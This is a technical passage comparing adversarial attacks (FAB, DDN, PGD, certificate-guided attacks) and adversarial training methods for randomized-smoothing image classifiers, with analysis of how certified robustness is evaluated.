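Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use the linear approximation to estimate where the boundary lies as well as how far away it is. Their attack, known as FAB, computes a margin against each rival class at the current point x′, and selects the class with the smallest M/‖∇M‖ in absolute value. Setting the linear approximation of that class's margin to zero defines a plane. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the nearest point on the plane to any point z is

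P(z) = z − [M(x′) + ∇M(x′) · (z − x′)] · ∇M(x′)/‖∇M(x′)‖².

DeepFool moves to roughly P(x′), which crosses the boundary quickly but doesn't keep the example near the original image. FAB moves to a weighted average of P(x′) and P(x), usually with a slight overshoot. The weight on P(x) increases with the distance from x′ to the plane, up to a fixed cap. After each success, FAB shortens δ by 10% and continues from there.

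The attack has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change its result. But a nonlinear transformation of the scores can, so the choice between probabilities, log odds and Φ⁻¹ matters on a smoothed classifier.

FAB needs a gradient for every rival class. On one CIFAR-10 network, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per query for FAB and 24 for DDN. On a smoothed classifier with 128 noisy copies and nine rival classes, FAB would need 1,152 backward passes per step. An attacker can reduce this to 128 by targeting only the runner-up class. Scionis and colleagues point out that the target only guides the search, and any wrong label still counts as a success.

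FAB's final search may be the most useful part for a smoothed classifier. It starts from a successful δ and uses the margins at both ends of the segment to estimate where the boundary crosses it:

new δ = δ · M(x) / (M(x) − M(x + δ)).

In the flat example, the original input has a Φ⁻¹ margin of 2, and a perturbation of norm 0.6 lowers it to −0.4. The formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, 0.6 × 2/2.4 = 0.5. The search needs no gradients, and it uses the size of the majority as well as the winning label. The perturbation it finds lies on the estimated boundary, so it still needs retesting and perhaps lengthening slightly.

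### Searching with certificates

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the certificate to set the step length. No attack can succeed inside the certified ball around x, so the search can skip that region. After a success, the attack uses R′, the certified radius at the successful point, to move back towards x without testing again for success.

Their Certification Aware Attack has two stages.

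1. While the label is still correct, the attack follows the normalised gradient that narrows the gap between the top two classes. The step has to leave the certified balls of all the points visited so far. The attack finds the exit point by binary search, which is pure geometry and needs no network evaluations, and goes a few per cent further.
2. Once the label is wrong, the attack moves straight back towards x, staying just inside the certified balls of the successful points. If the certified radius is zero, it first takes a minimal step to make the wrong class more certain.

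On the flat boundary, the first stage succeeds in one step, because the certified radius equals the true distance of 0.5 and a 5% overshoot makes the step 0.525 long. On a real network, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance. If the true remaining distance were always 1.56 times the certified radius, each step would leave about a third of that distance, and the attack would approach the boundary without ever crossing it. The attack therefore has a minimum step length, between 1/255 and 10/255 in the experiments.

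The attack also has a maximum step length, and when this is smaller than R, the attack no longer skips the certified ball. Cullen and colleagues found that this maximum was the main influence on the trade-off between success rate and perturbation size. The lowest maximum they tried, 20/255 (about 0.08), is well below the certified radius of many images.

The second stage suits noisy votes because the attack computes R′ from confidence bounds, which requires a clear majority for the wrong class, as the margin suggested for DDN does. With 1,000 draws and the paper's significance level of 0.005, the wrong class needs about 54% of the vote, so the shortest acceptable norm in the flat example is about 0.55. The retreat follows a nearly straight line, so it finds the boundary in that direction but does little to improve the direction, whereas DDN and FAB keep adjusting it near the boundary.

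### How much smaller the examples were

Cullen and colleagues attacked smoothed ResNet-18 networks at two noise levels. To get gradients, they replaced each vote with a Gumbel softmax, a random but differentiable approximation of it. They compared their attack with PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool, and with AutoAttack on the two smaller datasets. PGD was the strongest of these other attacks. The medians below include only successful attacks.

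| Dataset and σ | Success, certificate-guided | Success, PGD | Median norm, certificate-guided | Median norm, PGD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 7% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 14% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 44% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 58% |

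The new attack was also faster, taking about half a second per image on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.2 seconds for PGD. At both noise levels, its median CIFAR-10 example was 1.56 times the certified radius R from the original image, so for about half of the images it attacked successfully, the true distance to the boundary is between R and 1.56R.

The ImageNet reductions are the largest but the least reliable. If an attack fails on difficult images, its median excludes them. Pintor and colleagues avoid this by counting a failure as an infinite norm. At σ = 1.0, the certificate-guided attack succeeded on only 52% of images, so its median over all images would be close to the largest norm among its successes. We can't tell from the published medians which attack would have the lower median if failures were counted this way.

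Cullen and colleagues tuned their own attack more than the others. They tried 60 combinations of settings for it, ten for PGD, seven for Carlini and Wagner, and none for AutoAttack or DeepFool. On ImageNet, they tuned their own attack on 500 images, and PGD and Carlini and Wagner on 50. For all three, they preferred the settings that gave the smallest perturbations relative to the certificate, among those with over 90% success, but a search over 60 combinations has more chances to find a good one. They don't report the number of noise draws for any attack, so readers can't check whether the sampling was equal.

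The baselines were also poorly suited to finding small perturbations. PGD, as they define it, takes steps of fixed length and projects only onto the set of valid images. It has no norm budget and cannot move back towards x after finding an adversarial example. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, they chose one penalty weight per experiment, although Rony and colleagues had found that the best weight can vary enormously between images. Using a single weight probably explains much of the attack's median norm of 33 on ImageNet.

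A stronger comparison would include DDN, FMN and FAB, all with the same number of noise draws. It would also include PGD followed by an ordinary binary search back towards x, to show how much of any benefit comes from the certificate rather than simply from moving back. Scionis and colleagues published more recent work on minimum-norm attacks in 2026, but their attack pools are for deterministic networks, so they provide no evidence about smoothed ones.

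A further experiment used CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with MACER, a method that increases the certified radius during training. Their certified radii were about a tenth of those in the main experiment. Relative to the certificate, PGD's median perturbation was smaller than the new attack's at two of the three noise levels. At σ = 1.0, PGD also succeeded on 98% of images, compared with 59% for the new attack. The new attack's advantage seems to depend on having a large enough certificate, since one close to zero lets the attacker skip almost nothing.

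### Whether the certificate still holds

Cullen and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates can reduce security, and recommend keeping both certificates and class probabilities confidential. They agree that their attack doesn't compromise any certificate, since it finds its examples outside the certified ball. The disagreement is about whether knowing which region to skip makes the attacker's search easier.

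Keeping the certificate confidential makes no difference against a white-box attacker, because anyone with the network and σ can compute it by sampling. Confidentiality could matter for a remote service, but withholding only the radius would not be enough, since an attacker can reconstruct it from the class probabilities and σ. Even a guess of σ that was 50% too high reduced perturbation sizes in some of the paper's experiments. The paper therefore suggests releasing only the predicted label, but doesn't test how much this would help.

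Users may also misread a certificate as evidence that an input is genuine. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) used perturbations with large norms to produce adversarial examples with convincing certificates. These certificates were mathematically correct, but they guaranteed only that the classifier's wrong prediction was stable.

In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) measure an attack's strength by R′, the certified radius at the adversarial point. They constructed regions in which the base classifier provably misclassifies every point, then tested points from the middle of these regions on the smoothed classifier. Individual PGD examples, also computed on the base classifier, had on average only 16% to 48% of the certified radius of these points, depending on the network. By this measure, an exact minimum-norm example has zero strength because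 it lies on the boundary.

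## Adversarial training with each attack

Adversarial training uses attacks to improve a classifier. An attack alters the training images to fool the current network, which then learns to classify the altered images correctly. Salman and colleagues built such a training method on their attack on the smoothed probabilities, and called both SmoothAdv. The method can use either PGD or DDN steps, so their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether the choice between them matters for training.

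SmoothAdv uses adversarial training to try to produce a base classifier whose votes favour one class more heavily. Adversarial training provides no guarantee by itself, so the guarantee comes afterwards, from the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

### One training step

For each image x with label y, the training does the following.

1. Draw m noise vectors η_1 to η_m at noise level σ.
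2. Start from δ = 0 and take T steps of PGD or DDN, using the same m noise vectors at every step to estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss J.
3. Add the same m noise vectors to the attacked image. This gives m training images, x + δ + η_1 to x + δ + η_m, all with the label y.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the average cross-entropy over these images and those from the rest of the batch.

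The budget ε is zero for the first epoch (one pass through the training data), so the network trains with noise alone. The budget then rises linearly over the first ten epochs and stays constant after that.

The attack raises J, the loss of the average, while the weight update lowers its upper bound A, the average loss.

With T attack steps and m noise vectors, each image takes T × m gradient computations for the attack and m more for the update. Two steps with one noise vector therefore take three times as many computations as training on noise alone with one vector, and ten steps with eight vectors take 88 times as many. On CIFAR-10, training took from a few hours to a few days on one GPU. On ImageNet, it took two to six days on four GPUs. Salman and colleagues used only one noise vector there, with one PGD step or two DDN steps.

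They also varied m on CIFAR-10 and found that larger values tended to give higher certified accuracy, which they attribute to the stronger attack. But a larger m also averages each weight update over more noisy copies, which might help even without an attack. Training on m noisy copies with δ = 0 would separate the two effects.

The table of detailed results for different values of m also seems to be mislabelled. It is labelled as four-step DDN, but its entries for m = 1 match the paper's four-step PGD results, not its four-step DDN results. The label is worth checking before using the table to judge how m affects DDN training.

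### What each attack trains on

Adversarial training with PGD uses the point with the highest loss within distance ε of the input. Training with DDN uses the nearest point across the decision boundary, but if that point is farther than ε, it shortens the perturbation to ε. The two methods therefore differ only on inputs closer than ε to the boundary.

In a hypothetical example, an ordinary two-class network has flat boundaries, ε = 1, and both attacks solve their problems exactly. The difference between the two classes' raw scores falls by 4 for each unit the input moves towards the boundary.

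| Distance to the boundary | PGD: length of δ | PGD: loss | DDN: length of δ | DDN: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.86 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

PGD moves the first input far beyond the boundary, where its loss is three times that of the second. DDN moves both inputs to the boundary, where their losses are equal. Training with PGD therefore concentrates more on the most vulnerable inputs, some of which the network may be unable to learn to classify robustly. Once every input is more than ε from the boundary, the network trains on the same points with either attack.

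Rony and colleagues proposed training ordinary networks with DDN to gradually push the boundary away from each image. They concede that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of Madry and colleagues' standard method, which trains on the worst point in the ball. In practice, though, PGD only approximates that point.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on DDN examples was 67.6% accurate against perturbations of norm up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network of Madry and colleagues. At norm 1.0 the figures were 39.9% and 24.4%. The DDN network was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images (89.0% against 87.3%). The gap at norm 0.5 was almost the same under the Carlini and Wagner attack alone (67.9% against 57.1%), which suggests that including DDN among the three test attacks did little to favour the network trained on it.

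The comparison still says little about DDN as a training attack, because the two networks differed in other ways:

- Rony and colleagues used a network with 28 layers, and Madry and colleagues one with 34.
- The DDN network first trained for 200 epochs on unaltered images, then for 30 epochs on adversarial ones. The adversarial examples came from 100 steps of DDN, with the norm capped at 1.
- Rony and colleagues took the other network from a public repository instead of training it themselves. Madry and colleagues are best known for networks that resist ℓ∞ perturbations. If this was one of them, the test compared a network trained for the ℓ2 norm with one trained for a different norm, and that alone could explain the gap.

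A fair test would train the same network from the same starting weights with each attack, at the same ε.

### PGD and DDN on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues came closer to this by using the same architecture and training schedule for both attacks and publishing the certified accuracy of each classifier. The first three rows below use σ = 0.5 and, where there is an attack, ε = 2, two steps and one noise vector. Only ε differs in the last row.

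| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 63% | 44% | 28% | 15% | 10% |
| DDN, ε = 2 | 47% | 41% | 35% | 26% | 23% |
| DDN, ε = 0.5 | 63% | 47% | 30% | 19% | 14% |

At ε = 2, training with DDN gave more than twice the certified accuracy at radius 1.75 that training with PGD did, but it lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 by 16 percentage points. The PGD results were much closer to those of training with noise alone.

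Much of this gap arises because accuracy was more sensitive to ε with DDN than with PGD. With PGD, raising ε from 0.25 to 2 lowered accuracy at radius 0 only from 66% to 63% and raised accuracy at radius 1.0 from 25% to 28%. With DDN, the same change lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 64% to 47% and raised accuracy at radius 1.0 from 30% to 35%. Using the same ε for both methods therefore doesn't make them comparable.

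Comparing classifiers with the same accuracy at radius 0 is fairer. The classifiers trained with PGD at ε = 2 and DDN at ε = 0.5 both reached 63% there, and DDN had a modest advantage of two to four percentage points at every larger radius. Sampling error on the 10,000 test images is about half a point, but each row comes from a single trained network, and the published tables don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

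Training with PGD sometimes gave higher certified accuracy than training with DDN. Among the classifiers trained with one noise vector, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 56% with PGD (eight steps, σ = 0.25, ε = 1) and 54% with DDN.

The number of attack steps hardly affected certified accuracy. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 2, increasing it from two to ten raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 28% to 29% for PGD and left it at 35% for DDN.

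### How far DDN can move in two steps

DDN is designed to find the closest adversarial example, but two steps are too few to find it with the settings that Salman and colleagues report, so this design goal probably doesn't explain DDN's results.

The norm starts at 1 and changes by 5% per step. If the network classifies the starting image correctly, the norm rises to 1.05 after the first step, then falls to 0.998 if that step succeeded or rises to 1.103 if it failed. If the network gets the starting image wrong, the norm ends at 0.903 or 0.998. Every perturbation therefore has a length between 0.90 and 1.10 before clipping and the cap, whether the decision boundary is 0.1 or 5 away from the image.

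With a cap ε of 0.25 or 0.5, training shortens every one of these DDN perturbations to exactly ε, so they all have the same length, as perturbations from a fixed-budget attack usually do. Caps of 1 and 2 give final lengths that differ by at most about 10%, so they should train almost the same network.

On CIFAR-10, they didn't. Raising the cap from 1 to 2 lowered the accuracy at radius 0 at every noise level:

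| Noise level | DDN, ε = 1 | DDN, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 71% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 46% | 39% |

Differences this large and consistent are unlikely to be chance. The simplest explanation is that the CIFAR-10 runs started the norm at ε instead of 1. The perturbations would then have lengths between about 0.9ε and ε, and ε = 2 would be a much harsher setting than ε = 1. This is only an inference from the results, but it should be possible to check it against the training commands. According to kandi's *smoothing-adversarial*, an index page for the released code, the repository includes the exact command for each model.

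If the explanation is right, DDN again trained on perturbations of nearly fixed length, and stopping at the boundary explains little of its advantage. PGD and DDN take their first step in the same direction. With T = 2, each PGD step has length ε, so the first step reaches the edge of the ball, and the second is just as long and can change the direction of δ substantially. DDN's reported step length falls to 0.01 by the last iteration, so its second step barely changes the direction.

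This does not explain why ε has so little effect when training with PGD. After two steps, PGD's perturbations also have length ε, unless the two gradients point more than 120 degrees apart or clipping shortens the result. Training on perturbations of length 2 should greatly reduce accuracy at radius 0, as it did with DDN, but with PGD accuracy was only two points lower than with noise alone.

The network may have learned to weaken the attack without becoming much more robust. Rony and colleagues describe this as a known failure of training with one-step attacks, in which the network's gradients come to produce adversarial examples that are easy to classify, so the training loss is low. Using ten steps should have made this harder, but PGD's results stayed the same. Recording the length and loss of the training perturbations, and attacking the same noisy images with a stronger attack, would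 show whether this happened.

### The opposite ordering on ImageNet

On ImageNet, PGD responded strongly to ε and DDN hardly responded at all. These are Salman and colleagues' results for σ = 1.0:

| Training | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 44% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| PGD, one step, ε = 1 | 41% | 34% | 26% | 18% |
| PGD, one step, ε = 4 | 34% | 29% | 25% | 19% |
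| DDN, two steps, ε = 1 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 11% |
| DDN, two steps, ε = 4 | 44% | 34% | 22% | 12% |

PGD was now better at large radii, while DDN did no better than noise alone at radius 3.0. The test set had only 500 images, so each percentage has a standard error of about two points. An error of that size can't explain the seven-point gap at radius 3.0, but it could explain many of the smaller differences. The summary in the published version also lists slightly higher accuracies than the detailed table supports, such as 45% at radius 1.0, where the best individual classifier has 43%.

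At each of the three noise levels, DDN's rows for ε = 1, 2 and 4 agree to within three points at every radius, as one would expect if the norm started at 1. A cap above 1.10 would then never take effect, so comparing PGD and DDN at ε = 4 on ImageNet would mean comparing perturbations of length 4 with perturbations of length about 1.

At ε = 1, the two attacks should produce nearly the same perturbations. One PGD step goes to the edge of the ball along the first gradient. DDN goes almost as far in the same direction, and its second step, of length 0.01, turns the perturbation by about half a degree. The classifiers trained with the two attacks still differ, and more so at higher noise levels. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 54% with PGD and 56% with DDN, which is within sampling error. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was seven points higher with PGD.

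One possible cause is how DDN treats noisy images that the network already misclassifies. In its original form, DDN returns the smallest perturbation that succeeded. For these images that perturbation is zero, so the network trains on the noisy image without any attack. At σ = 1.0, the network gets fewer than half of the test images right even after a vote, so a large share of the training images would go unattacked. This would happen much less often at σ = 0.25. However, SmoothAdv's pseudocode trains on the point reached after the last step instead of the smallest success, so this explanation also depends on whether the code did the same.

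Neither method was consistently better across the two datasets. At large radii, DDN had higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and PGD had higher accuracy on ImageNet. On each dataset, the more accurate method at large radii was the one whose results changed with ε.

### Training with one noise vector

All the comparisons above used m = 1. The average over the noise then has only one term, so the loss is the base classifier's own, −log F(x + δ + η)_y, and the attack searches a ball of radius ε around the noisy image x + η. SmoothAdv with m = 1 is therefore ordinary adversarial training on noisy images.

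This is still a sensible way to train a smoothed classifier. If every attack finds its maximum, the expected training loss satisfies

E[max over δ of −log F(x + δ + η)_y] ≥ max over δ of E[−log F(x + δ + η)_y] ≥ max over δ of −log G(x + δ)_y.

On the left, the attacker sees the noise before choosing δ, so each draw can get its own perturbation. In the middle, the attacker must use one δ for all draws, which can only make the attack harder. The second inequality again follows from Jensen's inequality. The right-hand side is the worst smoothed loss within the budget, which the defender wants to lower, and the one-sample training loss is an upper bound on it.

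The bound can be loose. Suppose inputs are numbers and the network returns the correct class only between −1 and 1. Take x = 0, ε = 0.3, and two noise draws, 0.8 and −0.8. An attacker who can choose a different δ for each draw moves the first to 1.1 and the second to −1.1, so the network misclassifies both. An attacker who has to choose one δ for both draws can make the network misclassify only one, because a shift that moves one draw out of the interval moves the other towards the middle.

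One-sample training thus prepares the network for an attacker who knows the defender's noise, which no real attacker does. An attack with m = 1 can therefore be poor for evaluation but still useful for training, where the perturbation only has to be hard for the noise draw on which the network is about to train. Larger values of m make the training attacker more realistic, so less training is wasted on perturbations that can't work against the vote.

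### Attacking before or after adding the noise

Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with two simpler methods that use PGD on the base classifier. One trains on the adversarial examples as they are, and the other adds Gaussian noise to them first. SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy than either. All three methods used two steps and the same noise levels and budgets, and SmoothAdv used one noise vector.

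Salman and colleagues explain the result by the match between SmoothAdv's training objective and the objective of certification. But with m = 1, SmoothAdv also attacks the base classifier. Its only difference from the second method is the order of operations:

- PGD plus noise finds δ at the clean image x, then draws η and trains on x + δ + η.
- SmoothAdv draws η first, finds δ at x + η, and trains on x + δ + η.

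The order matters because the noise is much larger than the perturbation, so a direction that raises the loss at x may barely change it at x + η. In the second method, the perturbation may then act like a small random shift, which would make the method close to training on noise alone. If the boundary were flat, with the gradient in the same direction everywhere, the two methods would be equivalent.

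The experiment therefore supports attacking the noisy images that the network will train on. It doesn't test whether averaging over several noise vectors helps, because none of the three methods averages over them. Comparing different values of m gives better evidence for averaging, although m also changes the weight update.

Using one noise vector gives most of the benefit of adversarial training. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the best classifier trained this way had a certified accuracy of 36%, compared with 23% for training with noise alone and 38% for the best classifier in the whole search.

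### How much of the gain comes from SmoothAdv

For their headline results, Salman and colleagues choose the best classifier separately for each radius. On CIFAR-10, their search covers two attacks, five numbers of steps, four values of m, four noise levels and four budgets, or 640 combinations. The baseline from Cohen and colleagues has only four classifiers, one per noise level, so choosing the highest result favours Salman and colleagues.

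The gains are too large for the search to be the main explanation. At σ = 1.0 with two-step DDN, for example, all four budgets gave a certified accuracy of at least 25% at radius 1.0, compared with 22% for noise alone. But a difference of one or two points between PGD and DDN could easily come from the search.

SmoothAdv also made the votes less close. For the best CIFAR-10 classifiers at radius 2.0, certification abstained on 13.2% of images after training with SmoothAdv and 29.5% after training with noise alone. Both classifiers must have had σ = 1.0, since certification with 100,000 draws can't reach a radius of 2.0 at the next lower noise level.

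Extra data helped mainly at small radii. Salman and colleagues trained some classifiers first on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, then on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. They also used 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary network. Using both sources raised certified accuracy from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25, but left it at 18% at radius 2.0. Comparisons between training methods should therefore keep the data fixed, especially at small radii.

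### Training methods since SmoothAdv

Later methods have questioned whether the training needs an attack. MACER, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates the smoothed probabilities from several noisy copies and raises the certified radius directly. Its loss has two parts. The first is −log G(x)_y, which encourages the correct prediction. The second applies to correctly classified images and is proportional to

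max(0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(G(x)_y) − Φ⁻¹(the largest other smoothed probability)]).

Multiplying the bracket by σ/2 gives the certified radius, with smoothed probabilities in place of vote shares. Here γ is a target for the bracket, unrelated to DDN's γ. Images that have reached the target stop contributing, so training does not keep increasing the radii of easy images.

Attack-free training can take more computation than SmoothAdv, depending on the settings. MACER, which is attack-free, usually uses 16 noisy copies of each image and so takes 16 gradient computations per image. SmoothAdv takes 88 with ten attack steps and eight noise vectors, but only three with two steps and one vector.

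Consistency regularisation, which Jeong and Shin proposed in the same year, is even simpler. It penalises the network when its probabilities on individual noisy copies differ from their average. If the network's predictions on the copies agree, the vote is lopsided and the certified radius is large. The penalty needs at least two noisy copies but no attack, and it can also be added to SmoothAdv.

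SmoothMix (2021) still uses an attack. It follows the gradient of the smoothed loss without a norm limit, then trains on mixtures of the original image and the point it reached. The training label becomes less certain as the mixture moves away from the original, so the network learns not to be overconfident in the directions an attacker would choose. The method uses the attack to find a direction, so the attack doesn't have to locate the decision boundary exactly.

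CAT-RS (2023) adjusts the training to each image. If the network gets many noisy copies of an image wrong, the method trains only on the easier copies. If the network gets all of them right, the method searches near each noise vector for a worse one and trains on the hardest result. This search has a fixed budget, like PGD, but the method runs it only on images that the network already classifies correctly under noise. This addresses a weakness of training on the highest loss, which otherwise concentrates largely on images that the network is unlikely to get right.

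Another approach removes the noise before classification. In denoised smoothing, which Salman and others proposed in 2020, a denoising network cleans each noisy copy and an existing classifier labels the result. The two networks together form the base classifier f, so the certificate still holds. In 2022, Carlini and others used a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, as the denoiser. They reported that, without adversarial training, this method reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 56% for SmoothAdv.

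The newer system uses much larger networks and more training data, so this comparison favours it for reasons unrelated to attacks. Its advantage also shrinks at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, the diffusion approach certified about 36% of images, compared with SmoothAdv's 38%. A good denoiser helps most when enough of the image survives the noise, but under heavy noise it may produce a convincing image of the wrong class.

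The two lines of work have since begun to merge. FT-CADIS (2024) fine-tunes a classifier on denoised images, leaves out those whose content the denoiser seems to have changed, and adds an adversarial loss. Fixed-budget attacks are therefore still used in training for certified robustness, although strong results no longer require them. None of these later methods uses DDN. It is less clear whether the highest certified accuracies of 2026 depend on adversarial training, because gains from larger denoisers and classifiers are hard to separate from gains due to the training loss.

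## What each attack measures in an evaluation

A fixed-budget attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at one ε. A minimum-norm attack gives an upper bound on r*, the true distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. Together, the distances it finds for all the images give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε.

### Reading curves and norms

Evaluations of smoothed classifiers usually plot certified and empirical accuracy against the radius. Suppose that at radius 0.5 the certified accuracy is 43% and the empirical accuracy is 55%. The classifier then gets 45% of the images wrong, some without any attack and the rest under attack. The remaining 12% are neither certified nor misclassified, so true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 55%.

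The horizontal gap between the certified and empirical curves is the difference in radius at the same accuracy. If the certified curve reaches 43% at radius 0.5 and the empirical curve reaches it at 0.8, the true curve reaches it somewhere between those radii.

Median norms are easy to misread because papers often compute them only over images that the classifier got right before the attack. If clean accuracy is 65% and the median norm over those images is 0.8, robust accuracy at 0.8 is at most about 33%, not 50%. A failed search should count as an infinite norm. A single failure then makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite if fewer than half of the searches fail.

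### Three explanations for a gap

For a single image, the certified radius R and the norm of a confirmed adversarial example bracket the true distance:

R ≤ r* ≤ ‖δ‖.

The first inequality can fail with probability α. The bracket can be wide because the attack is weak, the certificate is loose, or the defender took too few certification samples.

The number of samples is the easiest to check. Suppose σ = 0.5, all 1,000 certification votes agree, and DDN finds an adversarial example of norm 2.4. The certified radius is 1.23. If the evaluator then takes 100,000 samples and 20 go to other classes, the certified radius rises to 1.68. A longer attack with more noise samples finds an adversarial example of norm 2.1. The bracket shrinks from 1.23–2.4 to 1.68–2.1, so too few samples and a weak attack account for more than half of its original width.

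The remaining 0.42 is harder to explain. If more draws don't raise R and stronger attacks don't lower the norm, the certificate is probably loose, but no attack can prove this. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that the vote shares alone can guarantee, so guaranteeing a larger one requires more information about the network.

### The certificate ceiling

A class with a true vote share of p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives α^(1/n), the lower confidence bound on p_A after a unanimous vote. No certificate can therefore exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however far away the boundary is. For α = 0.001, the ceilings are:

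| Certification draws | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 200 | 0.966 | 1.83σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 3 from the image, and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is at most 1.9 with 100,000 draws. A perfect minimum-norm attack finds an example at 3.0, about 1.6 times the certified radius. With 1,000 draws the ratio rises to 2.4. The gap comes from the limited number of draws, since the attack and the theorem behind the certificate are both exact.

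On a plot, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling. For σ = 0.25 and n = 100,000 draws, this drop is at 0.95. Its position depends only on σ, n and α, so it does not show the distance at which the classifier breaks down.

Raising σ moves the sharp drop in certified accuracy to a larger radius, even if the network's real robustness stays the same. Comparisons between noise levels should therefore include the number of images with a unanimous vote, because the certificate for those images mainly reflects the sampling.

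### When abstention counts as an error

With two classes, the prediction procedure needs 67 of 100 votes to return a label, so it abstains roughly half the time when the leading class's true share is about 66%. On a flat boundary, the share reaches this level about 0.42σ from the point where the classes tie. If abstentions count as errors, the attack therefore appears to succeed about 0.42σ too early.

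The zone of frequent abstention is at least as wide for other two-class boundaries, because the vote share can't change faster than it does near a plane. The width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, to 0.13σ with 1,000 draws and 0.013σ with 100,000.

*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) defines success more strictly. A point is adversarial at level P if the defender's sampled majority vote differs from the original smoothed prediction with probability at least P. At P = 0.5 this gives essentially the usual boundary, but a higher P requires a larger perturbation.

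These definitions give noticeably different distances on the flat boundary at distance 0.5 with σ = 0.5:

| What counts as success | Distance, 100 draws | Distance, 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| The defender abstains or errs half the time | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| The true vote is tied | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A sampled majority is wrong 80% of the time | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The prediction procedure returns the wrong label half the time | 0.71 | 0.51 |

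A report should list correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for both clean and attacked images. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an attack changes predictions or only makes the votes close enough for the classifier to abstain.

The two formulations also have to use the same definition of success. If a fixed-budget evaluation counts abstentions as successes but DDN searches for a tied vote, then with 100 draws DDN's distances will be at least 0.42σ longer than the fixed-budget results imply, even if both searches are perfect. To find the closest abstention, DDN would have to treat a step as successful once the correct class's share of the vote falls below about 66%.

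### The cost of a whole curve

Salman and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nine radii from 0.25 to 2.25. Attacking an image at all nine with 20-step PGD and 128 noise samples takes 9 × 20 × 128 = 23,040 forward and backward passes. One DDN run with 100 steps and 128 samples takes 12,800, and the distance it finds isn't limited to multiples of 0.25.

Running the attack at all nine budgets is unnecessary, though, because a binary search over them takes at most four runs, or 10,240 passes, which is slightly fewer than DDN takes.

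Counting the prediction draws changes the comparison again. The next table counts a backward pass as two forward passes and includes 100,000 draws for each full prediction. DDN's total also includes five retests of 10,000 draws each.

| Plan for one image | Gradient passes | Full predictions | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at all nine budgets | 23,040 | 9 | 969,000 |
| PGD, binary search | at most 10,240 | at most 4 | at most 431,000 |
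| DDN, five retests | 12,800 | 1 | 188,000 |

Most of DDN's saving comes from making fewer full predictions. An evaluator could reduce the PGD totals by starting each prediction with 1,000 draws and adding more only if the vote is close, with the significance level adjusted for repeated testing. This would remove much of DDN's advantage, so needing a distance for each input is a better reason to use a minimum-norm attack than saving computation.

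### How tight certificates are in practice

Salman and colleagues' attack on the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues gives some of the best evidence because it follows the gradient of the smoothed probabilities. As described earlier, certified accuracies bound the attacked classifiers' empirical accuracy from both sides. The bounds differ by at most 16 percentage points at all nine radii, so at most 16% of the images are undecided on these best-of-several curves.

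The same numbers also put an upper bound on the horizontal gap. Certified accuracy was 43% at radius 0.5, and the attack reduced accuracy to below 38% by radius 1.0, so accuracy under attack fell to 43% at less than twice the certified radius. The same calculation gives a factor of at most two at each of the five smallest radii. This fits the median ratio of 1.56 that Cullen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with their certificate-guided attack.

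Maho and colleagues report a far larger gap. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs and found adversarial distances at least 30 times the certified radii. Their main classifier was a standard ResNet-50 with smoothing at σ = 0.05 or 0.15. They also tested a version retrained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25.

The three attacks were black-box attacks, which use only the predicted label, and each could query the classifier up to 2,000 times. Such attacks can find valid adversarial examples, but they use much less information than a gradient attack. The certificates are therefore loose by at most a factor of 30, and probably by much less.

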